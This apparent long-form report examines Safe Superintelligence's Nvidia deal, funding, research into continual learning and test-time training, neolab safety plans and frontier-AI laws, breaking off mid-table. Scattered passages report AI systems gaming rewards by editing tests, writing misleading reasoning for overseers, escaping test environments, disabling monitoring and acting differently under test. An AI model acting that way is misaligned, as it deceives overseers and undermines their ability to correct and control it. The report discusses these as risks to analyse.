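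Neither company has disclosed how much computing power SSI had before, so outsiders can't tell how much a tenfold increase would give it. The increase also needn't require ten times as many chips, since each new chip does more work than an old one. FutureSearch forecasts that SSI will have about 0.29 gigawatts in 2028, the second-highest figure among the six neolabs it compares. That is less than a third of the gigawatt in Thinking Machines' agreement with Nvidia.

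The price is also uncertain. Bloomberg, the Financial Times and others reported that Nvidia would invest $5 billion, according to 智东西, while SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) cites Bloomberg only for "multiple billions". The companies announced neither the amount nor a new valuation. If Nvidia paid $5 billion and valued SSI at $32 billion before its money arrived, it got

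$5 billion ÷ ($32 billion + $5 billion) ≈ 13.5 per cent

of the company. At a higher valuation its share would be smaller.

Nvidia says it made the deal after getting "rare access" to SSI's research. This is the best public evidence that SSI has found something, because Nvidia employs people who can judge a new training method. But it isn't very strong evidence, because Nvidia makes money when SSI buys its chips, whether or not the research succeeds. Globes expects Nvidia to recoup its investment that way.

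Nvidia was also competing with Google. SSI had mainly used Google's AI chips, called TPUs, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*, and Google's parent, Alphabet, is an SSI investor. SiliconANGLE reported that Nvidia credited SSI with several significant research milestones, but the announcement mentions only "a new research direction".

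### How much has SSI raised?

Published totals range from $3 billion to more than $7 billion before the Nvidia deal, and from $7 billion to $8 billion after it.

| Source | Total | How it compares with the reported rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever, in Patel's interview, November 2025 | $3 billion | Matches the rounds of $1 billion and $2 billion |
| 智东西, citing the data company PitchBook, July 2026 | $7 billion before Nvidia's investment | $4 billion more than Sutskever's figure |
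| SiliconANGLE, also citing PitchBook, July 2026 | More than $7 billion | Doesn't specify whether Nvidia's money is included |
| Globes, August 2026 | $7 billion, with about $5 billion from Nvidia | Leaves $2 billion for the earlier rounds, $1 billion too little |
| FutureSearch, autumn 2026 | About $8 billion | Adds $5 billion from Nvidia to the earlier $3 billion |

Sutskever's figure is the best starting point, since the chief executive should know how much the company has raised. 智东西's version would require SSI to have raised another $4 billion between November 2025 and July 2026, and FutureSearch's list of funding rounds shows nothing close to that. More likely, PitchBook had already counted some or all of Nvidia's money. The most plausible totals are $3 billion before the deal and about $8 billion after it, but the second depends on a $5 billion figure that neither company has confirmed.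 Nvidia may also pay in stages, in which case SSI has received less so far.

### Why Sutskever thinks models learn badly

Sutskever told Patel that there were machine learning ideas the company couldn't discuss freely, including its explanation of why people learn so well. But he did describe the problem he wants to solve, which is that he thinks today's models are much worse than people at generalising, or using what they have learned in new situations.

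Sutskever compares two students who take up competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel both expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first, because developers train them on every problem they can find and variations of them. He also suspects that developers, often without meaning to, choose reinforcement learning tasks that look like the benchmarks they want to do well on, which can make a model's scores rise faster than its usefulness.

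His example was a coding model that fixes one bug by adding a second, then brings back the first when the user complains. That described the models of 2025. By October 2026 OpenAI's agents were finishing nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they were given. Such mistakes evidently don't prevent a model from completing long tasks, though they could still make it unreliable.

Sutskever thinks people learn faster probably because the brain uses a better general method of learning, which a machine could use too. He accepts that evolution gave people a head start in seeing and moving, which mattered to our ancestors for millions of years. But people can also learn to program from relatively few examples, even though their distant ancestors never wrote programs. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because programming may rely on abilities that evolved for language and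 planning. Sutskever also admits that nerve cells may do more computing than researchers think, which would make the brain harder to match. He has since described SSI's research as being about "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions", according to The Decoder.

### Back to an age of research

Sutskever divides the recent history of AI into an age of research, from about 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from about 2020 to 2025. Companies liked scaling because its results were predictable. But good training data is finite, and Sutskever doubts that using 100 times as much computing power would transform today's models. So he thinks the field has to look for new ideas again, this time with much bigger computers.

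He argues that SSI can do this because testing an idea takes far less computing than building the best possible product. He and two colleagues at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, on two graphics chips. No experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64.

Patel objected that researchers became convinced the transformer mattered by testing it at larger and larger scales, and SSI might not be able to do that for dozens of ideas. He added that OpenAI was spending an estimated $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever answered that the gap was smaller than it looked, because large companies divide their research among many projects and need much of their computing power to serve customers.

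Eight months later SSI arranged to get ten times as much computing power. This is consistent with Sutskever's earlier claim, which was only that SSI had enough to prove its ideas. "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling," the company wrote on X. If so, SSI now has to compete with OpenAI and Google at the stage where they have the greatest advantage.

### A fifteen-year-old who can learn any job

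Sutskever imagines SSI's system as a superintelligent 15-year-old, eager but without much knowledge, which could go out and learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Like a person, it would start with some basic skills and learn the rest at work, rather than already being able to do every job. In November 2025 he expected it to take 5 to 20 years to build a system that learns as well as a person.

A system like that would have to learn by trial and error in real workplaces, so it couldn't be finished in the laboratory. This is one reason the original plan has changed. When Patel asked if SSI still intended to go straight to superintelligence, Sutskever answered "Maybe". He saw reason to release something earlier because the research might take a long time and because people find it hard to prepare for powerful AI until they have seen it. He said he had come to care more about gradual release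 over the previous year, and that even the direct route would include it. Patel added that aircraft and the Linux operating system became safer mainly because people used them, found faults and fixed them.

Patel also worried that thousands of copies of one system could learn different jobs and then combine what they knew. The company that owned it might soon have a single model that could do everything. Sutskever expects competition to prevent this, with one company's AI becoming very good at litigation, say, and another's at a different difficult business. He thinks companies won't want to repeat learning that a competitor has already done. But he admitted that Patel had a valid argument, and Sutskever's answer is less convincing if copies can share their learning easily. Researchers don't yet know how to make copies do that reliably, partly because neural networks tend to lose old knowledge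 when they learn something new.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Continual learning means that a model keeps learning after it is deployed, without losing what it learned before. Most language models don't do this, because developers freeze their weights after training. Without a separate memory tool, a model given a document in one conversation has no access to it in the next.

Simply continuing to train the model can damage it. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network 17 sums that involved adding one. They then trained it on 17 sums that involved adding two, and it quickly lost its ability to do the first set. Its answers to 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 got worse at first too, even though both sums were in both sets. Researchers call this kind of loss catastrophic forgetting.

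A model with two weights, a and b, can show how it happens. The model multiplies its first input by a and its second by b, then adds the results. Suppose it has learned that the inputs (1, 1) should give 2, using a = 1 and b = 1. Its developers then train it only on a new example, in which (1, 0) should also give 2. Changing b has no effect because the second input is zero, so training raises a to 2 and leaves b at 1. The new answer is right, but (1, 1) now gives 3. The weights a = 2 and b = 0 would have been right for both examples, but training didn't find them because it didn't include the old example.

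The simplest remedy is replay, mixing old examples with the new ones. In the two-weight model, replay leads to a = 2 and b = 0, and the model forgets nothing. A company can replay some of its original training text. Keeping everything that millions of users have taught a model is much harder, and some of those users will want the company to delete their documents.

In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, published a method that needs no old examples, called elastic weight consolidation. It estimates how important each weight was for the old task and makes important weights harder to change. Training then minimises

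error on the new task + (λ ÷ 2) × Σ F(w − w*)²,

where w* is a weight's value after the old task, w is its value now, F is its estimated importance, and λ sets how strongly the method protects old knowledge. The method helped a single network learn several Atari games in turn, though it didn't play them as well as separate networks, each trained on one game.

The two-weight model shows one reason. Both weights mattered equally for the old example, so the penalty discourages changing either one. If the penalty for moving a is as strong as the penalty for error on the new example, training stops at a = 1.5 and b = 1. Both answers are then wrong by 0.5, even though other values of a and b would make both correct.

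### Test-time training

Test-time training updates some of a model's weights while it works on a problem. Yu Sun and colleagues introduced the name in a 2020 paper on image recognition. They trained a network to name the object in a picture and to work out how far the picture had been rotated. When the network received a new picture, the program rotated it by known amounts and briefly trained the network on the rotation task, which didn't require knowing what the picture showed. The adjusted network then named objects more accurately in damaged pictures, such as blurry ones.

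Language models can do something similar. In 2024 Ekin Akyürek and colleagues at MIT tested them on ARC, a set of visual puzzles that each come with a few solved examples. For each puzzle, the program made extra practice problems from the examples, trained a small set of additional weights on those problems, and then attempted the puzzle. This raised accuracy up to sixfold, and a model with 8 billion parameters solved 53 per cent of a public set of puzzles.

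The additional weights were specific to each puzzle, so the model started the next one without them. That avoids catastrophic forgetting, but the model also loses anything useful it learned. Test-time training becomes continual learning only if the model keeps the changes, which brings back the forgetting problem. Keeping them also makes the model more expensive to run. If each user's changes take 100 million weights, at two bytes each, a million users need 200 terabytes of storage. Any safety tests the developers ran before release were also on weights that have since changed.

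A December 2025 paper by Arnuv Tandon and colleagues, some of them at Nvidia, applied the idea to long documents. An ordinary transformer uses all the earlier text to process each new word, so it gets slower as the document grows. Their model uses only a limited stretch of recent text and stores what came before by continuing to train some of its weights as it processes the document. With 128,000 tokens of text, it ran 2.7 times faster than an ordinary transformer and predicted text about as well. But it was much worse at finding one exact detail in a long document, probably because the weights keep a summary and lose some of the wording.

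### The August 2026 rumours

In early August 2026 Gavin Baker, whose firm Atreides is an investor in SSI, said on a podcast that the company planned to release its first model that month. On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, posted that he had access to a new model that would be the most important release of the year, but he didn't name the model or the company. The same day the AI commentator Andrew Curran passed on an unverified rumour that a laboratory outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) reported these claims and linked them to SSI.

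The next day Globes reported that a launch could come by early the following week. It described a model that updates its weights while reading a document, a technique called test-time training, and reported estimates that SSI had stopped these updates from making the model forget. One of its sources was a Toronto researcher who posted about a model that knew everything the researcher had written in 15 years. That researcher didn't name the company either, and an ordinary language model with a search tool could give much the same impression.

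The claim that SSI uses test-time training is therefore a rumour. It fits Sutskever's interest in systems that learn at work, but anyone who had heard the interview could easily have guessed it for that reason. Casado's post is particularly weak evidence, because Andreessen Horowitz also invests in other laboratories, including Thinking Machines. Only Baker is known to have named SSI and given a date, and his firm would benefit if other investors became more excited about SSI.

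As of mid-November 2026, SSI had still released nothing and had announced no funding since the Nvidia deal. In August, FutureSearch estimated a 38 per cent chance that SSI would release or announce something before the end of the year, but it has since cut that estimate to 8 per cent. It estimates a 42 per cent chance that SSI will still have shown the public nothing by the end of 2028, and thinks the first release will most likely be a research paper or demonstration.

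These forecasts are based on little evidence, and the fall from 38 to 8 per cent suggests that the earlier one depended heavily on Baker's remark. FutureSearch also misdates Sutskever's interview with Patel to July 2026, so it treats his comments about gradual release as a recent sign that SSI may launch something. He made them eight months before the Nvidia deal.

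## Does a separate laboratory make safe superintelligence more likely?

On its website, SSI promises to develop safety and capabilities "in tandem" through engineering and scientific breakthroughs, but it doesn't name a method. Other neolabs give more detail about safety, though their goals differ. The table separates what five of them promise from what they have shown.

| Laboratory | Stated aim | How it would make AI safe | Published safety research | Outside safety testing |
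|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | Safe superintelligence | Safety and capabilities together, without details | None | None known |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Superintelligence that learns from its own experience | No company plan known; Silver's earlier essay suggests letting people correct rewards | None known | None known |
| Recursive Superintelligence | AI that improves itself | Automatic checks for cheating, and AI that attacks other AI to find flaws | Reports of cheating in its first experiments | None known, though others can check the experiments |
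| Thinking Machines Lab | AI that extends human will and judgement | Testing models, monitoring their use and sharing methods | A joint study of developers' rules for their models | None known |
| AMI Labs | World models that can plan and that people can control | Limits built into the planner | None known | None known |

Of these five neolabs, only SSI has made safe superintelligence its goal, although Business Standard's headline presents neolabs in general as betting on it. Kahn calls superintelligence the stated mission of neolabs in general. Of the other four, that description fits Ineffable and Recursive best. Several neolabs pursue superintelligence and several promise to be careful, but that doesn't mean several have a plan for safe superintelligence.

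Thinking Machines has contributed the most conventional safety research. In October 2025 John Schulman, then its chief scientist, and researchers working with Anthropic published a study of model specifications, the documents that set out how developers want their models to behave. They wrote more than 300,000 questions that forced a model to choose between two principles, and put them to 12 leading models. The models disagreed sharply in more than 70,000 cases, often because the specifications contradicted themselves or left a gap. The study is useful to any developer, but it covers today's chatbots and does not address superintelligence.

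AMI Labs' idea comes from LeCun, who has argued since 2022 that developers should build limits into the part of the system that chooses actions. In the earlier example of the robot pushing a cup, a guardrail could add a penalty of 100 to any action that sends the cup off the table. The hard push would then score 115 instead of 15, and the robot would choose the gentle one, which scores 18. Users can't talk the planner out of this rule the way they sometimes can with a chatbot. But the rule works only if the developers thought of the harm in advance and the world model predicts it correctly.

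### What "safe" could mean

In 2024 Sutskever compared the safety of superintelligence to nuclear safety, as he had in an earlier interview. *Ilya Sutskever's thoughts on AI safety (July 2023)*, an annotated transcript of that interview, notes that he discussed human control of a superintelligence only by analogy with preventing a reactor meltdown. By this standard, an AI is safe if it doesn't cause a catastrophe. GZERO Media objected that such a system could still be racially biased, make things up or deceive its users. Deception matters even under this narrow definition, because an AI that deceives its testers can hide a catastrophic flaw.

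Nuclear safety also sets a higher standard than SSI has met. Engineers can calculate how a reactor overheats, but nobody has a comparable theory of how a superintelligence would fail. Inspectors visit reactors, and operators have to report accidents.

A "safe" AI can also mean an obedient one that people can direct, correct and switch off. Thinking Machines and AMI Labs come closest to this sense. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues that an AI doesn't need human-like motives to be safe in this way. He is answering Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that training will produce AI with alien goals and that this will end in disaster. He replies that an AI with strange motives can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter, and that people could use such AI to help make the next generation safe.

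Ineffable's investors, Huang and Lin, describe its plan as building a mind "that is not a copy of our own". If Carlsmith is right, this is less alarming than it sounds. But a language model is trained on millions of descriptions of what people want and consider harmful. Ineffable's superlearner would start without these, so its developers would first have to get it to understand an instruction.

A third possibility is an AI with good values of its own. Sutskever favoured this in the November 2025 interview with Patel, where he proposed an AI "robustly aligned to care about sentient life". He thinks it may be easier to build than an AI that cares only about people, because the AI will itself be sentient. He argues that people feel for animals because the brain uses the same circuits to model others as to model itself. Whether an AI would be sentient is disputed, and people farm billions of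 animals despite their sympathy for them. Another problem, raised by Patel, is that AIs could eventually vastly outnumber people. An AI that cared equally about every sentient being might then put other AIs' interests first. Sutskever accepted that his criterion might not be the best one.

The three meanings can conflict. Suppose the owner of a superintelligent system orders it to shut down while it is running a programme that prevents a great deal of animal suffering. An obedient AI would stop, one that cares about sentient life might refuse, and one designed only to avoid catastrophes could do either. SSI has kept its slogan since 2024, but its founder has used it to describe at least two different goals, and passing a test for one wouldn't show that the company had achieved the other.

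### The case for working without products

Sutskever's main argument is that companies in the market have to join a "rat race" that forces difficult trade-offs. A company with no customers doesn't have to rush out a model when a rival releases one, and it can spend six months on a safety problem without losing sales.

Sutskever had reason to worry about this. He co-led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, to which the company promised a fifth of its computing power in 2023. OpenAI disbanded the team after he and Jan Leike left the following year, Fortune (2025) reports. According to Fortune (2024), Geoffrey Hinton told Bloomberg that people like Sutskever had wanted to spend significant resources on safety, while people interested in profits, like Altman, had not. Hinton supervised Sutskever's doctorate and never worked at OpenAI, so his account is neither neutral nor first-hand, but it agrees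 with Leike's complaint.

Sutskever also has a technical reason for working on safety and capabilities together. He suspects that unreliable generalisation makes models both bad at learning and hard to align. For example, a developer who wants working programs may reward a coding agent whenever its program passes the tests, and the agent may learn to edit the tests instead. A person given the same task would usually understand what the developer meant. If SSI found a way to make AI generalise as people do, it might make AI both more capable and easier to align.

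This could be right, but an AI can understand what people want without wanting it too, as a con artist does. Current models also offer some evidence against the hope. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that more capable models are better at gaming their rewards. Sutskever could fairly answer that those models use the approach he wants to replace.

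A new laboratory can also choose a method because it is easier to control. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks researchers can steer progress and have so far mostly steered it towards self-improving AI, according to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *An Alien Mind*. A large company with a successful product has little reason to start again with a different design, so the freedom to choose a more controllable method is probably the best argument for separate laboratories.

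But a lab that is free to change the method could also lose something useful. Today's models often write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act, and developers use this to catch bad plans. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models show less of their reasoning, and sometimes write a misleading version for the people watching. Even so, some readable reasoning is better than none. AMI's systems would plan with encodings, and Ineffable's wouldn't know a human language at first, so they might not produce any.

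### What testing in private can miss

Because SSI is secretive, nobody outside the company and its investors can check whether its safety work is ahead of its capabilities. Sutskever's own account makes this lack of outside scrutiny harder to accept. In an interview with The Star, *Ilya Sutskever on how AI will change and his new startup* (September 2024), he compared SSI's project to climbing a mountain and said the most important safety work would take place once the company reached the top. Some of that work has to wait, because researchers can't study a system that doesn't exist. But SSI would then be doing it when the system was already dangerous, and perhaps before anyone else knew the system existed.

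Private testing also finds fewer rare faults than public use does, which was Patel's objection to going straight to superintelligence. Suppose an AI fails badly in a share p of its tasks. The chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Setting this to 5 per cent gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the developers can be 95 per cent confident only that the AI fails less than about once in 3,300 tasks. A million users making ten requests each a day could still meet up to 3,000 failures daily. The company would discover the problem within hours of release, even though its tests had missed it.

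Public use helps most with faults that people can survive and correct. It is a dangerous way to find out that an AI will seize power if it gets the chance. The calculation also assumes that the AI behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere, but an AI that recognises a test may behave differently. So neither private testing nor gradual release is enough for the worst failures, though gradual release does give people practice with earlier, weaker systems and gives governments time to react.

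### An AI that changes after the test

Continual learning makes the testing problem worse, because tests done before release cover only the model as it was then. In a 2025 essay, *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, the alignment researcher Seth Herd argues that a model that keeps what it learns will gain new beliefs and habits, and that its effective goals may change with them.

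A hospital might use such an AI to manage its waiting list, and managers might praise it whenever the list gets shorter. After a month, the AI could learn that removing patients who don't answer the phone is a very effective way to shorten the list. Tests before release would have missed this behavior because the AI had not yet learned it. If the developer then combines what thousands of copies have learned, which is the situation Patel worried about, the behavior could spread to other hospitals.

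Retesting every copy would be expensive. If a thorough set of tests cost $50,000 and 1,000 customers each had a copy that changed every week, testing would cost $50 million a week. A developer could instead collect the changes, test one combined version and release it only if it passed. It could also keep the old weights to undo a bad update. Both precautions are sensible, but they slow the learning that customers are paying for, and a company facing competition would be tempted to skip them.

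Sutskever's plan depends on this kind of learning, so SSI can't finish its safety work in private, however long it goes without a product.

### How long can a laboratory ignore its investors?

SSI says that its team, investors and business model are "all aligned" to achieve its goal. Sutskever told Patel that how SSI would make money would become clear later, and the company can leave that open while its cash lasts.

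The cash may not last as long as the research. At 2 kilowatts per chip, the 0.29 gigawatts that FutureSearch forecasts for SSI in 2028 would run 145,000 chips. Renting them at the middle of the price range used earlier, $137.5 million per 1,000 chips over three years, would cost

145 × $137.5 million ÷ 3 ≈ $6.6 billion a year.

SSI has probably raised roughly $8 billion, which would pay for about 14 months of computing on this scale. Sutskever expected the work to take 5 to 20 years. His forecast and the price of computing are both rough estimates, and chips may get cheaper. But SSI will probably need much more money well before it finishes, and investors can ask for a product in return.

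### Does another laboratory make everyone less safe?

After leaving Anthropic in September 2026, Jacob Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Fortune, 2026). The alignment researcher Samuel Marks said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, and that researchers still have only methods that can nudge AI towards better behaviour (Fortune, 2026). A new laboratory, even one with careful founders, gives existing laboratories another competitor to fear.

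A simple example shows what a careful newcomer has to do to reduce the overall danger. Suppose three laboratories each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, independently of one another. The chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9 per cent.

A fourth laboratory opens that is twice as careful, with a 1 per cent chance. If the others carry on as before, the total rises:

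1 − (0.98³ × 0.99) ≈ 6.8 per cent.

But if the fourth laboratory publishes a safety method that lowers the risk at each of the other three to 1.5 per cent, the total risk falls to about 5.4 per cent. The numbers are invented, and real laboratories aren't independent, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures. To reduce the total risk, the newcomer has to do more than be safer than its competitors. It also has to make them safer, take researchers and money away from them, or replace them.

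SSI can't do the first of these while it keeps its methods secret. It could publish its safety research and keep the rest to itself, but Sutskever believes that safety and generalisation are one problem, which would make the safety research hard to separate from the rest. He told Patel that a successful new kind of AI would at least show other companies that something different was possible, and that they would then try to work out how it was done. The companies trying would include less careful ones.

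Sutskever is more hopeful about what happens next. He expects companies to become "much more paranoid" about safety once AI feels powerful, and fierce competitors to begin working together. He wants to limit the power of the strongest systems, though he doesn't know how. Some of this has come true. In November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for AI laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). According to Mowshowitz's summary, Pachocki has said that OpenAI will hold back further scaling by itself if necessary but can't solve the problem alone.

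Such an agreement would be much weaker unless the neolabs joined it. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stopped at some level and Recursive or SSI did not, the neolab would become the less responsible competitor that Marks described. An agreement would also be harder to reach among dozens of companies than among three.

### What happened to OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic both started with safety as a central aim, so they are the closest thing to a test of whether founders' intentions last. OpenAI's record is more discouraging than Anthropic's, because it turned from a non-profit into a company that sells products, and many of the people who cared most about safety left.

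Anthropic has sometimes accepted losses over safety. In early 2026 it refused Defense Department terms on safety grounds, and the department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks hours later, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). The episode shows that a company with customers can still refuse terms it considers unsafe, but that refusing may achieve little if another company makes a deal the same day.

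In August the two companies acted contrary to what their founding stories alone would suggest. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cybersecurity risks. Anthropic announced that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The models were different, so OpenAI wasn't necessarily the more careful company.

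OpenAI and Anthropic have also warned about the dangers of AI while releasing larger models and preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. In September Anthropic's alignment lead quoted chief executive Dario Amodei's warning that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. Mills reports that Anthropic has since listed on the stock market.

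These histories support Sutskever's view that products and investors put pressure on safety. They don't show that SSI will escape that pressure. OpenAI also had no product in its early years, but the need to pay for computing changed it, and SSI has the same need. Anthropic's sales have also paid for much safety research that other companies can read and copy, while SSI has released nothing anyone could use.

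### Is a model safe if it stays inside the company?

A laboratory without products keeps all its models internal, and OpenAI and Anthropic now also face the question of whether that makes models safer. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Mills that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some wanted to keep future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company's responsibility starts in training and includes its own use of models.

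Anthropic makes its money by releasing models, so it has an interest in that answer, but events support the answer. During internal testing in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes from test environments. These models could cause trouble without any customers, as long as they had a connection to the outside world.

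Companies also give internal models important work. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) that Anthropic used an unreleased model, called Model 2, "heavily" for coding, agent tasks and producing data, and had no plans to release it. By May 2026 Claude models were writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its own software, according to The Next Web. An untrustworthy model in that position could plant a flaw in the program that trains its successor, or in the tests meant to catch it.

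Keeping a model internal prevents some harm. Criminals can't ask it to design a weapon unless they steal it, and the company can switch it off without cutting off millions of customers. But outsiders can't notice if something is wrong, and a very powerful model gives a great advantage to the few people who control it. Mills describes a compromise some people favour, in which companies keep their strongest models internal and sell narrower products for science, mathematics or business. This would limit misuse but do little to reduce the dangers inside the company.

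The argument applies even more to neolabs. Recursive wants its AI to redesign itself, which is about the riskiest task a company could give an internal model. SSI has perhaps 50 employees, who would have to guard, test and monitor the model while trying to improve it. A frontier lab can give each of those jobs to a separate team.

### Non-profit alternatives

Researchers who want to escape commercial pressure can start a non-profit instead of raising billions from investors. Yoshua Bengio started one, LawZero, in Montreal in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors. If SSI has raised $8 billion, it has raised more than 250 times as much.

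LawZero wants to build what Bengio calls Scientist AI, which would explain and predict things without having goals of its own. One use would be to supervise other AI. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and a program would block the action if the estimate exceeded a fixed limit. With a limit of one in a million, for example, the program would let an agent send an ordinary email but would probably stop it from copying its own weights to another computer.

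The plan avoids the problem of giving a powerful AI the right goals, at least for the supervisor. It still needs accurate estimates for rare and unfamiliar actions, where there is the least evidence to learn from. A supervisor with much less knowledge than the agent may also fail to detect the danger. Somebody could also turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out its answers.

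The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a non-profit whose founders include cryptographers, argues that testing can find failures but can never rule out an important kind of failure. It wants to define a safety property exactly, design a system that has it, and prove this before anyone uses the system. It also wants to learn which guarantees are impossible. Cryptographers have succeeded with this approach partly because they can state precisely what an attacker must not be able to learn. "Don't harm people" is much harder to define, so RESI may end up with strong guarantees about narrow properties, such as which files an AI can change.

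LawZero and RESI don't have to earn a return, and both can publish their findings, so a frontier lab or a neolab could use their methods. Their weakness is funding, since $30 million wouldn't pay for a frontier training run. If a method has been shown to work only on small models, nobody will know whether it is safe for a superintelligence, so LawZero or RESI would eventually have to persuade a richer organisation to try it.

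## Which safety rules cover a laboratory with no product?

Four laws now set safety rules for companies that train the largest AI models. Three are similar state acts in California, New York and Illinois, and the fourth is the European Union's AI Act. A neolab that trains such a model without releasing it has a few duties under the state acts, but probably almost none under the European one until it prepares to release the model.

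### The American thresholds

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model. It becomes a "large frontier developer" only if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

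The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same two thresholds. So does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require yearly outside audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

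Imagine a neolab that has raised $5 billion, has no revenue, and trains one model with a trillion parameters on 50 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, the run takes

6 × 10¹² × (5 × 10¹³) = 3 × 10²⁶ operations,

which is three times the threshold. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the run costs roughly $400 million to $480 million at the rental prices used earlier, so the laboratory can easily afford it. SSI may soon be able to do the same. With the 145,000 chips that FutureSearch's forecast implies for 2028, it could pass 10²⁶ operations in about eight days.

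The $5 billion doesn't make the imagined laboratory a large developer, because money from selling shares isn't revenue. A regulator might try to count the interest on its cash, but at 4 per cent that would be at most $200 million a year.

The rule about affiliates could cover some laboratories that have no sales. A laboratory's affiliates include any company that controls it. AMD owns World Labs, so AMD's revenue would count if World Labs trained a frontier model. Nvidia has a stake in SSI, but its revenue probably wouldn't count, because a minority shareholder doesn't usually control a company.

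### What the imagined laboratory must do

Suppose the laboratory has no controlling shareholder and works in all three states. Location matters because the RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A laboratory with no product could avoid the act by working elsewhere.

| Duty | Who has it | Does it bind the imagined laboratory? |
|---|---|---|
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York, Illinois) | Every frontier developer | Yes, including incidents inside the company |
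| Alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident threatens lives | Every frontier developer | Yes |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers (California, Illinois) | Every frontier developer | Yes |
| Publish basic facts about a model on release | Every frontier developer | Only if it releases the model |
| Publish and follow a safety framework (from 2028 in Illinois) | Large developers | No |
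| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large developers | No |
| File a disclosure statement (New York, Illinois) | Large developers | No |
| Pay for a yearly independent audit (Illinois, from 2028) | Large developers | No |

Only some of these duties apply to a model used solely inside the company. All three acts define deployment as giving a third party access to the model, so a laboratory that keeps its model to itself never has to publish the basic facts. It must still report some internal incidents. If the model secretly turns off its monitoring software outside a test, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, the laboratory must report it even if nobody is hurt. Theft of the model's weights, however, counts as an incident only if somebody dies or is injured.

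The laboratory also has to notice an incident before it can report it. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they test for dangerous capabilities and manage the risk of a model evading oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of the risks from internal use. These duties would suit a company that only uses its models internally better than the other duties would, but they don't apply to a neolab without revenue.

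If the laboratory released its model, it wouldn't have to publish much. The basic report covers things like the release date, the languages the model can use, its intended uses and a way to contact the company. Only large developers also have to publish the results of their risk assessments and describe how far outside evaluators were involved. If the laboratory launched a product in March 2027 and sold $600 million worth by December, it wouldn't become a large developer until 1 January 2028.

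The duties that do apply are hard to enforce. California and New York reserve their fines for large developers, as does the Senate-passed version of the Illinois bill, which also contains the whistleblower rules. If the imagined laboratory failed to report an incident, it would face no fine under any of the three measures, though other laws might apply.

California's whistleblower rules are an exception, because employees can go to court themselves and recover their legal costs if they win. But the special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which could be almost nobody at a company of 50 people with no safety team. Other staff would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

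### When the European rules begin

The EU's AI Act has no revenue threshold. A general-purpose model that takes more than 10²⁵ operations to train is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from hackers. On the assumptions above, a training run of that size would cost only about $13 million to $16 million.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies these rules, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means. A developer can seek an exemption by arguing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but the Commission doesn't accept safety measures as a reason for an exemption. A company that released a "safe superintelligence" in Europe would have the same duties as any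 other developer.

These duties apply to companies that place a model on the EU market, wherever they have their offices. The act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. For the imagined laboratory, the result depends on what it does with its model:

| What the laboratory does | Do the duties apply? |
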